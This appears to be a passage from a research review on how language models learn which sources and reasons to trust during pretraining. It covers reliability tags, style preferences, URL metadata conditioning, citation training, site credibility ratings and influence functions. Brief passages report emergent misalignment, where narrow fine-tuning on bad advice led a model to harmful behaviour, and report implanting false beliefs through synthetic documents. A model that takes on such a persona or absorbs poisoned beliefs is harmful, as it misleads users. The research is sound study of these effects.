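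Joshi and colleagues tested this on Alpaca, an early open assistant, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. From Alpaca's activations on the question alone, a simple classifier could predict whether the answer would be truthful with an F1 score of about 65%, which is better than guessing but far from reliable. Fine-tuning on truthful answers raised the share of truthful answers to 164 other questions from 39% to 74%, and fine-tuning on untruthful ones lowered it to 10%. Because these questions were factually unrelated to the training questions, Joshi and colleagues concluded that training had switched the model between personas it already had. Fine-tuning on ordinary trivia brought no such improvement.

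Part of the gain may have come from learning to answer "no", which is often the right answer in TruthfulQA. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthful fine-tuning raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, while untruthful fine-tuning lowered it to 31%. There is therefore stronger evidence that a model can carry unreliability over to new subjects than that it can carry over reliability.

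Joshi and colleagues also trained small models on arithmetic equations from named sources. Each operation had a true and a false meaning, so that combining 3 and 2 might give 5 (addition) or 1 (subtraction). Some sources appeared with only three of the four operations, and the models were tested on the fourth. If the training data included sources that were nearly always right about everything, the models predicted true answers on the fourth operation for sources with a good record on the other three, and false answers for sources with a bad record. Predictions for sources with mixed records varied much more from run to run.

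In another version, every fully observed source was right about some operations and wrong about others. The model then predicted that even the source with the best record would be wrong about the fourth operation, because the source it most resembled was wrong about that operation. Apparently, a model can learn that accurate claims come with sound explanations only if they usually do in its training data. If many health pages combine accurate advice with invented mechanisms, the model could learn that pattern instead.

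Later research has supported the idea that models learn characters from text. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that fine-tuning GPT-4o on incorrect advice in one field produced harmful behaviour on unrelated questions, and slightly more of it when the errors were subtle than when they were obvious. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the origin of the internal features behind such behaviour, and mostly found stories about villains and domination. A villain is a much more distinctive character than a health writer who is right about exercise and wrong about sweat, so these results don't establish that models form a persona for such a writer.

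A model may also recognise a source without using what it knows about that source. Wen and colleagues also gave their saved versions of OLMo 3 roughly a hundred biographical facts about an unnamed historical figure. Later versions of the 32-billion-parameter model correctly named one such figure about 90% of the time. But when the questions required a further step, such as naming the person's doctor, accuracy swung between 20% and 95% from one saved version to the next.

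### Learning more from a reliable source

The evidence so far mostly concerns what a model predicts while it is reading. A bad reason does lasting harm only if the model uses it elsewhere, so it matters whether a model learns more from text that seems reliable. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. In implicit meta-learning, ordinary training changes how a model learns from later text, without being designed to.

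The experiment replaced the names of 4,000 famous people with random aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. The training text included definitions, which linked an alias to a name, and questions with answers, such as "What did xyz do? Queen". Each definition began with one of two tags, both random six-character strings. Definitions and questions were in separate documents, so a model had to connect them itself.

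In the first stage, Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on definitions and questions about most of these people. Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers, so if one said that xyz was Cleopatra, then xyz was a queen in the answers. Those with the unreliable tag always conflicted with the answers. In the second stage, they trained the model only on new definitions, about 320 for each tag, with no questions to show whether the definitions were right. They then asked it about the new aliases.

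The model answered questions more accurately about aliases whose definitions had the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the difference "small but significant", and it held across 20 repetitions. It was larger when they directly asked for the name behind an alias. The training loss was almost the same for both tags, so the model could reproduce both kinds of definition about equally well, but it relied more on those with the reliable tag when it answered questions.

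The result most relevant to mixed documents came from making the tags imperfect. When the tag matched the quality of a definition 95% of the time, the model relied more on wrong definitions with the reliable tag than on right definitions with the unreliable one. The source's general record mattered more than whether a particular statement fitted the other evidence. When the tag was right only half the time, the model ignored it and relied on whether each definition was consistent with the answers.

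In the test where the answers were names, definitions with a brand-new tag worked better than those with the reliable tag, which is hard to fit into this account. The model may have learned to discount the unreliable source more than to rely on the reliable one, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they are unsure how to explain the result. It disappeared when they combined the two stages into one.

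The main effect has a partial explanation. A gradient is the direction in which training on a text would adjust a model's parameters. After the first stage, the gradients of new definitions with the reliable tag were more similar in direction to the gradients of the matching questions, so learning such a definition also moved the model towards the right answers. The model probably wasn't retrieving the tag when it answered, because a classifier couldn't recover the tag from its activations on the question.

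It is hard to say how strong this effect would be in pretraining. The effect first became noticeable in a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and grew with model size, so it could be stronger in today's much larger models. But it weakened as batch size increased, and developers use very large batches for pretraining. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also used only toy datasets. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites a second 2023 study, by Berglund and colleagues, that found the same preference for reliable sources. The 2025 paper interprets the effect as a model inferring a hidden cause, the source's reliability, from its consequences.

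### A preference for formal writing

Ordinary pages don't begin with a label that indicates reliability unless developers add one, such as a web address. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark for media literacy in models, argues that models must therefore tell sources apart mainly by superficial features of style.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, had already found that style affects which of two conflicting texts a model favors. They invented 1,000 people and wrote two biographies of each, which disagreed on details such as birthplace and university. One biography might be in the style of a newspaper and the other in the style of a novel. After fine-tuning Llama 2 on equal numbers of both, they measured how often it gave the newspaper's version the higher probability, where 50% would mean no preference.

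| Preferred style | Other style | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | Novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report | Novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper | Social media | 60.7% |
| Correct spelling | Poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Newspaper | Scientific report | 50.3% |

The preference for newspapers over novels was just as strong when the test sentences were in the style of a novel, so the model wasn't simply matching styles. Larger Pythia models had a stronger preference for newspapers over social media.

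Li and colleagues think models learn which features go with information that the rest of the training text supports. To test this, they attributed some biographies to invented newspapers and varied how many other biographies agreed with each newspaper. With equal support, the model had no preference. When most of the other biographies agreed with one newspaper, the model also preferred that newspaper's account of people for whom there was no other evidence. The same method could remove the preference for newspaper style over novels, and it reversed the preference when support favored the novels nine to one.

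Judging a claim by the text around it would usually help a model, since newspapers are more accurate than novels about where people were born. But the model learns which kinds of text agree with other text, and agreement is not the same as accuracy. If hundreds of well-written pages repeated a false explanation, their agreement would lead the model to trust their style more. The model might also give more weight to a bad reason on a health page because the page is carefully edited.

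A later study, *Believe It or Not* (2025), found no such benefit from credentials. It implanted false facts in a model by fine-tuning it on up to 40,000 artificial documents per fact. The model accepted the false fact about equally whether the documents mentioned real, well-known people and institutions, believable invented ones, or no names or affiliations at all. Replacing technical language with everyday language reduced acceptance on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic. Acceptance depended much more on whether the documents agreed with one another and stated the false fact directly.

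Differences in experimental design may explain why this result seems to conflict with the earlier ones. In *Believe It or Not*, all the documents supported the same false fact, so the model never had to choose between a credible document and a dubious one. Krasheninnikov's model had first learned what each tag meant, and Li's had to choose between two versions of each biography. Apparent credibility may therefore matter mostly when sources conflict. Even then, preferences of around 60% are modest, and a moderate difference in how often the model reads each version could outweigh them.

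### What six sound claims could do for two bad reasons

Suppose there are two kinds of page, equally common. On reliable pages 95% of statements are sound, and on unreliable pages 60% are. Once the kind of page is fixed, each statement's soundness is independent of the others. Suppose also that a model already recognises some of a page's statements as sound or bogus. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the page is reliable are then

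odds = (0.95/0.60)^s × (0.05/0.40)^b

where s is the number of statements it recognises as sound and b the number it recognises as bogus. Each sound statement multiplies the odds by about 1.6, while each bogus one divides them by 8. A single recognised error therefore outweighs four sound claims.

Each row of the table applies this to one statement on the health page, which the model judges without being able to check it directly.

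| Statements the model recognises | Statement it can't check | Chance the page is reliable | Chance the statement is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any | 50% | 78% |
| Six sound claims | The toxin story | 94% | 93% |
| Six sound claims and the bad argument about the uncle | The toxin story | 66% | 83% |
| Five sound claims and both bad reasons | Beginners should build up slowly | 13% | 65% |

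If the model recognises only the sound claims, its estimate of the chance that the toxin story is sound rises from 78% to 93%. If it recognises both bad reasons, its estimate for the good advice about building up slowly falls from 78% to 65%. In this example, whether the surrounding claims raise or lower an estimate depends on how much the model has already learned. A model with little training, or one trained on many pages that repeat the toxin story, is more likely to overrate bad reasons.

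The result also depends on treating claims and reasons as equally good evidence about a page. Suppose instead that half of all reasons are sound, however accurate the rest of the page is. The toxin story would then have a 50% chance of being sound, even with the six sound claims around it. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), a paper on how models weigh testimony, describes this as a problem of claim-dependent credibility, where a single rating can't show that a source is reliable about some things and not others. A model that had learned this would keep separate estimates for a page's facts and its explanations.

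Real models also depart from Bayes' rule. In one experiment in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), models from the Gemma and Qwen families answered multiple-choice questions after reading which answer a predictor had chosen and how accurate the predictor was. Both models moved substantially towards the predicted answer even when the stated accuracy was 25%, which is no better than guessing among four options, and when it was 0%, which means the predicted answer must be wrong. They also moved more when the stated accuracy was 1% than when it was 5%. If models learn from web pages in a similar way, they could give a bad reason some credence just because it is on the page, however unreliable the page seems.

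There is experimental evidence that a source's good record can make a model more likely to believe its false statements, and that errors can make a model less likely to believe the correct claims around them. The best evidence for the first effect comes from the imperfect tags in Krasheninnikov's study, and the arithmetic sources in Joshi's study gave similar results. The best evidence for the second is the drop in Llama 3's confidence after two false sentences. Nearly all of these experiments used simple facts stated without reasons, and sources that were either mostly right or mostly wrong.

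The relationship between prediction and learning is also more complicated than it appears in the table. If a model predicts sound reasoning on a page and can distinguish a bogus reason from a good one, it will give the bogus reason a low probability, so training will push harder to raise that probability in that context. The model may or may not then repeat the reason in other contexts, and none of these studies measured that for a bad reason on an otherwise sound page.

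A direct test would need a set of unfamiliar bad reasons for true conclusions. Researchers could put each reason on two versions of a page, one with sound claims around it and one with recognisable errors, keeping the style and length the same. They could then train a separate model on each version and ask both models to explain the conclusions in a new setting. If the model trained on the sound pages gave the bad reasons more often, the sound claims would have made it more likely to accept them. Adding unfamiliar sound claims to both versions would show whether the recognisable errors made a model less likely to learn those too.

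## Does telling the model where a text came from help?

Telling the model where a text came from seems to help somewhat. In several experiments, models trained with each page's web address in front of its text matched the benchmark scores of ordinary models trained on much more text. The gains are only about a point, seem to depend on fairly long prompts, and may have little to do with how reliable each source is. Mixed documents are a particular problem because one address covers the whole page, so the health page's six sound claims and two bad reasons would all get the same label.

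### Putting the address before the text

A model reading an unlabelled page has to work out from the text what kind of source it comes from. *Steerable by Design* (2026), a paper on controlling what models write, expresses this as

p(x_t | x_<t) = Σ_f p(x_t | x_<t, f) × p(f | x_<t)

where f is the source, for example Wikipedia or Reddit. The first factor is the prediction for a known source, and the second is the model's estimate of which source it is reading. Suppose that an encyclopedia follows "Exercise protects the heart because" with a sound reason 90% of the time and a forum does so 30% of the time. A model that is 80% sure it is reading the encyclopedia should expect a sound reason with a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. If it knew the source, the probability would be 0.9 or 0.3.

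Metadata conditioning supplies the source directly. In the version by Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, called MeCo, a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org" comes before each document for the first 90% of training. The loss covers only the document:

L = −Σ_t log p(x_t | c, x_<t)

Here c is the address, which the model reads but doesn't learn to predict. The addresses are removed for the last 10% of training so that the model learns to work without them. A model trained with addresses throughout averaged 50.3% on ten benchmarks when tested without them, compared with 55.7% for an ordinary model and 56.7% for MeCo.

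These models had 1.6 billion parameters and were trained on 160 billion tokens of DCLM text. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so MeCo needed a third less data. MeCo also raised the average for models with 600 million to 8 billion parameters, and when the training text came from two other datasets.

The one-point gain was small and uneven. Scores rose by 5.2 points on a set of science questions but fell by 1.6 on questions about social situations. Gao and colleagues trained each model only once, though they argue that results vary little between runs. MeCo gained 3.3 points on TruthfulQA, but an ordinary model gained 2.6 when trained on more text, and so did one trained on more strictly filtered text. The result is therefore weak evidence that addresses in particular make a model more truthful.

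### Scrambled addresses

These gains apparently come from grouping related documents and don't depend on the model recognising names like "wikipedia.org". When Gao and colleagues replaced each address with a random string, such as "7dsjuj3a-olp0", the average score was still 56.7%. It was 56.6% when they used short topics written by a language model, such as "technology leader biography", and 56.2% when they kept only the end of the address, such as "org".

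Reliability could still play a part. All of a site's pages share the same random string, so a model can learn what those pages are like, including how often they agree with other text. The tags in Krasheninnikov's experiment were random strings too, and the model learned which one went with correct definitions. The result with topics is harder to explain this way, because a topic doesn't identify a source. Gao and colleagues leave open whether the model learns to prioritise useful sources or simply better organises its training text, without learning which groups are good.

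Names do matter when someone prompts the finished model. On a common-sense test with no worked examples, putting the address of a trivia site before each question raised MeCo's score from 54.7% to 60.9%, while the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive content, lowered it to 53.6%. Gao and colleagues also made up a suitable address for each benchmark, such as "factquizmaster.com", which raised MeCo's average from 56.7% to 57.2% but hardly changed the ordinary model's.

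An invented site has no record of accuracy, so the model must be responding to the words in its address. The address therefore prompts the model for a certain kind of text. If sites with respectable medical names often repeated the story about sweat and toxins, a respectable medical address could make the model more likely to repeat it.

### Coarse and fine labels

Developers often have a quality score and a topic for each page, as well as its web address. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, compared all three as labels. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, leaving the label off a random 10% of the text throughout training. After 60 billion tokens, a model trained with full web addresses reached the benchmark average that the model trained without labels reached after all 100 billion. Quality scores and topics didn't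 speed up training, and adding the quality score to the address removed the address's benefit.

This seems to conflict with MeCo's good result for topics. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) offer a likely explanation: labels need to be fine-grained. The rounded score in the earlier study could take only three values because FineWeb-Edu has a cut-off of 3. In the new study, they also tried the score to two digits, so a page scoring 3.7 was labelled 37 instead of 4. They replaced a fixed list of 576 topic-format combinations with free-form descriptions from a language model.

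| Label before the text | Average over nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| Quality score, three values | 46.6% |
| Quality score, two digits | 47.3% |
| Topic and format, 576 combinations | 46.7% |
| Topic and format, free description | 47.3% |
| Site name only | 47.2% |
| Full web address | 47.7% |

The model trained with the two-digit score reached the ordinary model's final average after 60 billion tokens, as did the one trained with the address. The model trained with free-form descriptions reached it after 80 billion. The earlier study therefore showed only that coarse quality and topic labels don't help. MeCo's topics were also free-form descriptions, so its result is consistent with this. The two papers report identical scores for the coarse labels, apparently from the same training runs, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first on that point.

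Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi also tried MeCo's schedule, with the unlabelled text at the end, and got 46.7%, no better than ordinary training. They suggest that differences in datasets, models or testing software could explain the disagreement with MeCo. Any of these could matter when the effects are a point or less.

A full address can also contain words that appear on the page, such as "/wiki/Bill_Gates", which the model can copy. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues attribute the faster fall in training loss to this kind of copying, so a lower loss with addresses doesn't show that the model has learned anything about the source.

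They also tried putting the label after the text and training the model to predict it. This is closer to judging a page, because the model has to infer the label from the text. The three-value quality score raised the average to 47.1%, and the free descriptions to 47.3%. The two-digit score helped less, at 46.8%, possibly because predicting it used too much of the model's capacity.

Labels also changed what the models represented. A classifier could predict a page's FineWeb-Edu quality score most accurately from the activations of models trained with addresses or two-digit scores. But a model could represent that score well without distinguishing good reasons from bad ones.

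### When labels make a model worse

The benefit in *URLs Help, Topics Guide* appeared only when the prompt included five worked examples. Without examples, the model trained with URLs scored 46.9% and the ordinary model 46.7%. An earlier experiment with artificial languages suggests why. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with five levels of grammatical rules. Each level had two possible sets of rules, which made 2⁵ = 32 grammars. A label could reveal which set was used at none, one, three or all five levels.

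Half of the training sentences had these labels, and the rest had blanks. Higuchi and colleagues then gave each model the start of an unlabelled sentence and checked whether it finished the sentence grammatically.

| Levels revealed in training | 5-token prompt | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| 1 | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
| 3 | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.6% |
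| 5 | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

Detailed labels badly hurt performance with five-token prompts. With longer prompts, the models trained with one or three levels of labels did slightly better than the model trained without labels, while the most detailed labels never clearly helped.

Higuchi and colleagues explain this with essentially the formula from the start of this section. Labels make it easier to learn the first factor, the prediction for a known source. But a model that can use the label gets less training in the second, working out the source from the text. After five tokens, a classifier using the activations of the models trained with detailed labels identified the grammar with about chance accuracy. A longer prompt makes the source obvious, so these models can then benefit from their better predictions for a known source. The average next-token loss on unlabelled text was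 almost the same for all the models, so a developer who monitored only the loss would have missed the problem.

With real web pages, by contrast, labels made little difference on short prompts. The grammars are also much simpler than natural language, and the models trained on them had no final training stage without labels. Still, people ask many short questions. "Why does exercise protect the heart?" contains hardly any clue about whether the answer should resemble a careful source or a careless one, so a model might gain nothing from having learned to separate the two by their labels.

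### Training a model to name its source

The methods so far use the label to help the model predict the text. A model could instead learn to name the document its answer came from, so that a reader could check the reasons given there. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, tried this on 100,000 artificial documents, each containing facts about several imaginary people. A document's identifier combined the first three letters of each person's surname, as in "bro-goo-aus-joh".

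In the first stage of training, a model with 1.1 billion parameters was trained on all the documents with their identifiers. In the second, it was trained to answer questions and cite identifiers, using only half of the documents. The test used questions about the other half, so the model had to connect facts and identifiers that had appeared together only in the first stage.

How well the model cited documents depended on where the identifier appeared. When it appeared once, at the start or end of a document, the model could rarely cite the right document. Khalifa and colleagues think this is because the model associated the identifier with the whole document and not with individual facts. When the identifier came after every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the questions correctly, and for those it named the right document first 47.3% of the time. Repeating the identifier increased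 the number of tokens by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Putting the identifier once at the end and having the model recite the rest of the document before citing it was less harmful.

Documents containing more facts were harder to cite. The method worked only with several copies of each document, each with its sentences in a different order. In a corpus of real web pages, the same fact appears on many pages in different words, so it was unclear whether the method would work there.

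Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this on real text in a follow-up paper, *Cite Pretrain*. They continued training a 7-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia articles, web pages and scientific papers, along with newly invented documents, using titles as identifiers. The simplest version put the title after each passage, and another put it after each fact, as Khalifa and colleagues had done. A third version, called active indexing, also trained the model on synthetic questions and answers that restated the facts and linked them with titles in both directions. The table shows citation precision, the share of citations that supported the answer or matched the correct document.

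| Documents | Title after each passage | Title after each fact | Active indexing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 24.1% | 20.5% | 30.9% |
| Web pages | 8.9% | 11.2% | 29.3% |
| Scientific papers | 2.4% | 2.5% | 32.6% |
| Invented documents | 2.4% | 2.5% | 24.4% |

Placing the title nearer to each fact, which had worked on the artificial biographies, barely helped with real documents. Extra passes over the invented documents didn't solve the problem either. The model named the title of a complete document 74.6% of the time, up from 27.0%, but named the source of its own answer only 6.0% of the time, down from 7.8%. With active indexing, the two rates were 95.2% and 54.2%. Memorising which title belongs to a document is evidently much easier than linking the title to a single claim in it.

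Active indexing used about seven times as much synthetic text as original text. At that ratio, the 5.93 trillion tokens in the Olmo 3 mix would need about 42 trillion synthetic tokens. This kind of training is still unusual. The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) found that 72% of studies on attributing answers to a model's own knowledge tested models without changing their architecture or training data.

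Even a perfect citation shows only where a statement came from. For web pages, Huang and colleagues counted a citation as correct if the cited page supported the statement. If a model repeated the story about sweat and toxins and cited the health page, its citation would count as correct. A reader who followed it could at least see that the page offered no evidence for the story.

### Estimating the credibility of a website

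A web address doesn't show how reliable a site is, so a developer who wanted to label sites by credibility would need ratings, and experts have rated only a tiny share of the web. In *CrediBench*, Kondrup, Sabry and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the missing ratings from a December 2024 map of the web with 45 million sites and about a billion links. The expert ratings they used covered about 11,500 sites, or at most about one in 4,000 of those on the map.

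Some models used only the links, and another used text from each site. The text came from a site's three longest and three shortest documents, even though a large site such as GitHub had about 20,000. The models predicted a credibility score between 0 and 1 that combined six expert sources. Guessing the average score for every site gave a typical error of 0.167. The text model reduced this to 0.137, and the best link model reduced it to 0.129, about 23% less than guessing. Links and text therefore both carry some information about credibility, but even the best model's error is large compared with the error from guessing the average.

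Another approach is to have a language model rate the sources. *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (Yang and Menczer, 2023; 2025 version) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta on 7,523 news sites, giving them only each site's name. The models' ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.79 with one another but only 0.50 with expert ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Agreement between models is therefore poor evidence that their ratings are right. The models also rated liberal outlets too favourably.

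Some errors came from confusing one site with another. Five of the nine models mistook the website of the American Lyme Disease Foundation for that of the Animal Legal Defense Fund, which has a similar address. Larger models more often declined to rate unfamiliar sites, and only 41% of the sites received a rating from all nine models. These models date from 2024, and newer ones probably recognise more sites. A detailed rubric may also help. In *NewsBench* (2026), a model applying experts' standards sorted sources into six tiers with an average F1 score of 0.75.

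The expert ratings have limits too. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) describes Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, which are widely used, as contested and centred on English-language media. The choice of rating can also change a conclusion. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found that the sites cited in Google's AI answers were very slightly more credible than ordinary search results by the combined expert score, but very slightly less credible by a measure based on links between news sites.

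### One label for many claims

A rating for a whole site also hides how the site's errors are distributed. Suppose one site has 75 entirely sound pages and 25 entirely bogus ones, while another has 100 pages like the health page, each with six sound statements out of eight. If the pages are the same length, 75% of the statements on each site are sound, so a rating based on that share would be the same for both. Labelling each page would separate the sound pages from the bogus ones on the first site. On the second, every page would get the same label, which wouldn't identify the two bad statements.

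Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, came closer to rating individual pages. They had a language model check 25,141 articles from 300 sites against search results and mark each one as factual, misleading or mixed, meaning it combined accurate information with inaccurate or unverifiable information. They then predicted each site's factuality rating from the shares of the three types, with recent articles weighted more heavily, and got 95% right. The health page would plausibly count as mixed because of the story about sweat, but it might well pass as factual if the uncle were its only bad reason.

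A site label could still affect which reasons a model gives. In the earlier example, sound reasons followed "because" 90% of the time in the encyclopedia and 30% of the time on the forum. If the two supplied equal amounts of text and the model couldn't otherwise tell them apart, it would give a sound reason a probability of 60%. With the label, it could learn a separate rate for each site, which would lower its average loss on the choice between a sound and an unsound reason from 0.67 to 0.47. Someone could then get sound reasons more often by putting the encyclopedia's address in a prompt, and the developers wouldn't have to discard the forum's true claims.

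This works only if bad reasons are more common on some sites than on others. If the encyclopedia and the forum repeated the toxin story equally often, the label would make no difference. *MAPLE* (2026) found a modest but consistent benefit from keeping such labels in news text, but it points to a similar condition. Its method suits questions with several valid answers that a label can tell apart, such as who is president, which depends on the date. The toxin story isn't valid on any site, so a label can at most show where people tend to repeat it.

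None of these studies measured whether labels change the reasons a model gives for a true claim. The nearest evidence comes from Krasheninnikov's experiment with imperfect tags, where a source's general record outweighed the accuracy of a particular definition. Similarly, correctly labeling a health site as mostly reliable could lead a model to learn the site's few bad reasons more readily.

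## Which documents shape the way a model reasons?

When models solve simple maths problems, they seem to rely mainly on documents that demonstrate a method, and much less on documents that contain the answer. A bad method could therefore do more damage than a false fact, because a model can apply it to many questions, but the main study of this reliance didn't test bad methods. Further training on junk social media posts did make models worse at reasoning, but mostly because they skipped the reasoning, not because they reasoned badly. Some of the decline also occurred after training on ordinary web text.

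### How influence functions work

The most direct way to find out what a document taught a model would be to train the model again without that document and compare the two models. Doing this for each of millions of documents would take millions of training runs. An influence function estimates the difference using a single trained model. Unlike source-aware training, it doesn't require the model to have learned where its information came from.

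Suppose the developers gave one document x a small extra weight ε in training. The model's parameters θ would end up slightly different, and so would the probability of any given answer. The influence of x is the rate of that change:

I(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here L(x, θ) is the next-token loss on the document, and f(θ) is the log-probability that the model gives to the answer. ∇ is the gradient, a list of how fast a quantity changes as each parameter increases. The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the total training loss curves.

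The formula follows from the total loss being at a minimum at the end of training, where its gradient is zero. The extra weight adds a gradient of ε∇L(x, θ), which moves the parameters until the curvature of the loss produces an equal and opposite gradient. This changes the parameters by −εH⁻¹∇L(x, θ). Multiplying this change by the gradient of f gives the change in the answer's log-probability.

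In a model with one parameter, the gradients and the curvature are single numbers. If the document's gradient is −2, the curvature is 4 and the answer's gradient is 3, the influence is −3 × (1/4) × (−2) = 1.5. An extra weight of 0.01 would raise the answer's log-probability by about 0.015. If the answer's gradient were −3 instead, the influence would be −1.5, and the document would make the answer less likely. The formula does not depend on whether the document or the answer is correct.

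For a model with billions of parameters, H would have billions of rows and columns, so researchers use approximations, such as treating the layers of the network as independent.

### Documents that show a method

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied influence functions to two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Scoring all the pretraining data for one question would take about as much compute as pretraining itself, so they sampled 5 million documents (about 2.5 billion tokens).

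They ranked these documents for 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions per model. One factual question was how tall the world's tallest mountain is. The reasoning questions were simple maths problems. Both models calculated the slope of a line through two points. The smaller one also did two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, and the larger one solved linear equations. Each "answer" included the steps the model wrote out.

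Ruis and colleagues then searched the 500 most influential documents for each question, the top 0.01%, for its answer. For factual questions, they found it 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For reasoning questions, they found it only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one. Some of the missing answers were in the sample but ranked lower. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found documents outside the top 500 that contained steps of the solution.

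The documents that ranked highly for reasoning often showed how to solve that type of problem. The top 100 documents included at least one that gave the method for finding a slope, as code or as an equation, for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. One of these documents was a JavaScript function that calculates the slope as a step in finding the equation of a line.

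Documents also tended to have a similar influence on different questions of the same type. If a document made the solution to one slope problem more likely, it usually did the same for slope problems with different numbers. This pattern was absent for most factual questions. It also mostly disappeared for control questions that resembled the maths problems but required no reasoning, although some of it seemed to come from the formatting of the steps. Individual documents usually had less influence on reasoning answers than on factual ones, relative to the amount of information in the answer.

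The main weakness is the sample, which might have missed rare, highly influential documents that contained the answers. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely, since a model would hardly need rare documents to subtract and multiply small numbers. They also ignored the influence of fine-tuning data and tested no reasoning outside mathematics.

### If the method is a bad one

A false fact mostly affects questions about that fact, but a false method could affect every question of its type. Suppose a page defines the slope of a line upside down, as (x₂ − x₁)/(y₂ − y₁). For the points (1, 2) and (3, 8), the correct slope is 6/2 = 3, but the page's method gives 2/6, or about 0.33. A model that learned this method would get almost every slope question wrong.

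The same results also suggest that the damage is limited. If each document contributes only a little to a model's reasoning, one upside-down formula among many correct ones should hardly matter. A bad method would probably have to be common to do much harm.

Ruis and colleagues didn't compare sound methods with faulty ones, and they chose types of problem that each model solved at least 80% of the time. They found that code was overrepresented both among the documents that made solutions more likely and among those that made them less likely, and they left open what distinguishes the two groups. A document can contain a faulty method and still help. One highly ranked document was a multiple-choice question that listed a wrong formula for the slope, with sums in place of differences, and then identified the right one.

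If the finding extends to ordinary arguments, anecdotes could do harm even though a model is unlikely to repeat any particular one. The stories about the uncle and the marathon-running grandmother both draw a general conclusion from one relative. Thousands of unrelated anecdotes could therefore teach a model to argue this way, just as documents with different numbers can teach it to calculate a slope. The next section covers experiments that trained models directly on faulty reasoning steps.

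### How well influence functions find the right documents

Influence scores are estimates, and researchers have only recently checked them by retraining models. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained small models with and without the sentences that carried a particular fact or grammatical pattern. They kept the cases in which only the model trained with those sentences had learned the fact or pattern, then ranked the training sentences by influence to see whether the removed sentences ranked highest.

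The rankings contained relevant sentences on average, but their quality varied a lot. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten contained the pattern. For facts, such as Paris being the capital of France, at most 35% of the top ten mentioned both Paris and France. With Wikipedia as the training text and the method that was most consistent overall, 66% of the top ten mentioned only one of the two names. Some were fragments, like "Buenos Aires, October 23."

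The formula also assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with large models. Sindlinger and colleagues used much smaller models than Ruis and colleagues, and earlier research suggests that influence functions find more abstract connections in larger models. Still, a high rank is only moderate evidence that a model learned something from a particular document. The slope result is stronger evidence than any single ranking because similar documents ranked highly across many questions.

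### Changing the documents and training again

Researchers can change the training data instead of relying on estimates. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Rewriting History* with OLMo 2, an open model whose developers published the pretraining data in its original order and saved versions of the model from many points in pretraining. They picked questions that the model first learned to answer during a short stretch of early pretraining, replaced related documents in that stretch with unrelated ones, and reran the stretch from the version saved just before it.

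For simple facts, they first replaced every document that mentioned both names, such as Paris and France. Accuracy fell but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above what the model would have achieved by always guessing the most common answer. It fell to that level only when they replaced every document that mentioned either name, which was 17% to 44% of the documents.

Exam questions often don't have two names to search for, so Nadkarni and colleagues used search software to find the 1,000 best matches for each question. They also tried the reverse experiment, moving matching documents earlier in training to see whether the model would learn the answers sooner. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model with keyword search. Guessing would get about 25% to 28% of the questions right.

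| Test | Learned questions, original data | After removing matches | Questions not yet learned, original data | After adding matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 84.8% | 46.8% | 13.6% | 53.7% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 78.0% | 65.3% | 14.9% | 34.5% |
| SciQ (science) | 80.6% | 50.6% | 11.9% | 59.4% |

The documents affected what the model learned, but removing them didn't erase that knowledge, and adding them didn't guarantee that the model would learn it. Some of the knowledge that remained may have come from earlier training data, which the researchers left unchanged, or from connections between several documents.

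Another reason is that the search often found the wrong documents. Nadkarni and colleagues had GPT-5 judge samples of the matches, and it found that only 9.8% to 61.3% contained enough information to answer the question, depending on the test and the search method. For example, a question about what herpetologists study was matched with an explanation of how to tell amphibians from reptiles, which GPT-5 judged insufficient. Its judgements agreed only moderately with a human annotator's (kappa = 0.54). Keyword matches had a larger effect on learning than embedding matches, even though embeddings are supposed to capture meaning.

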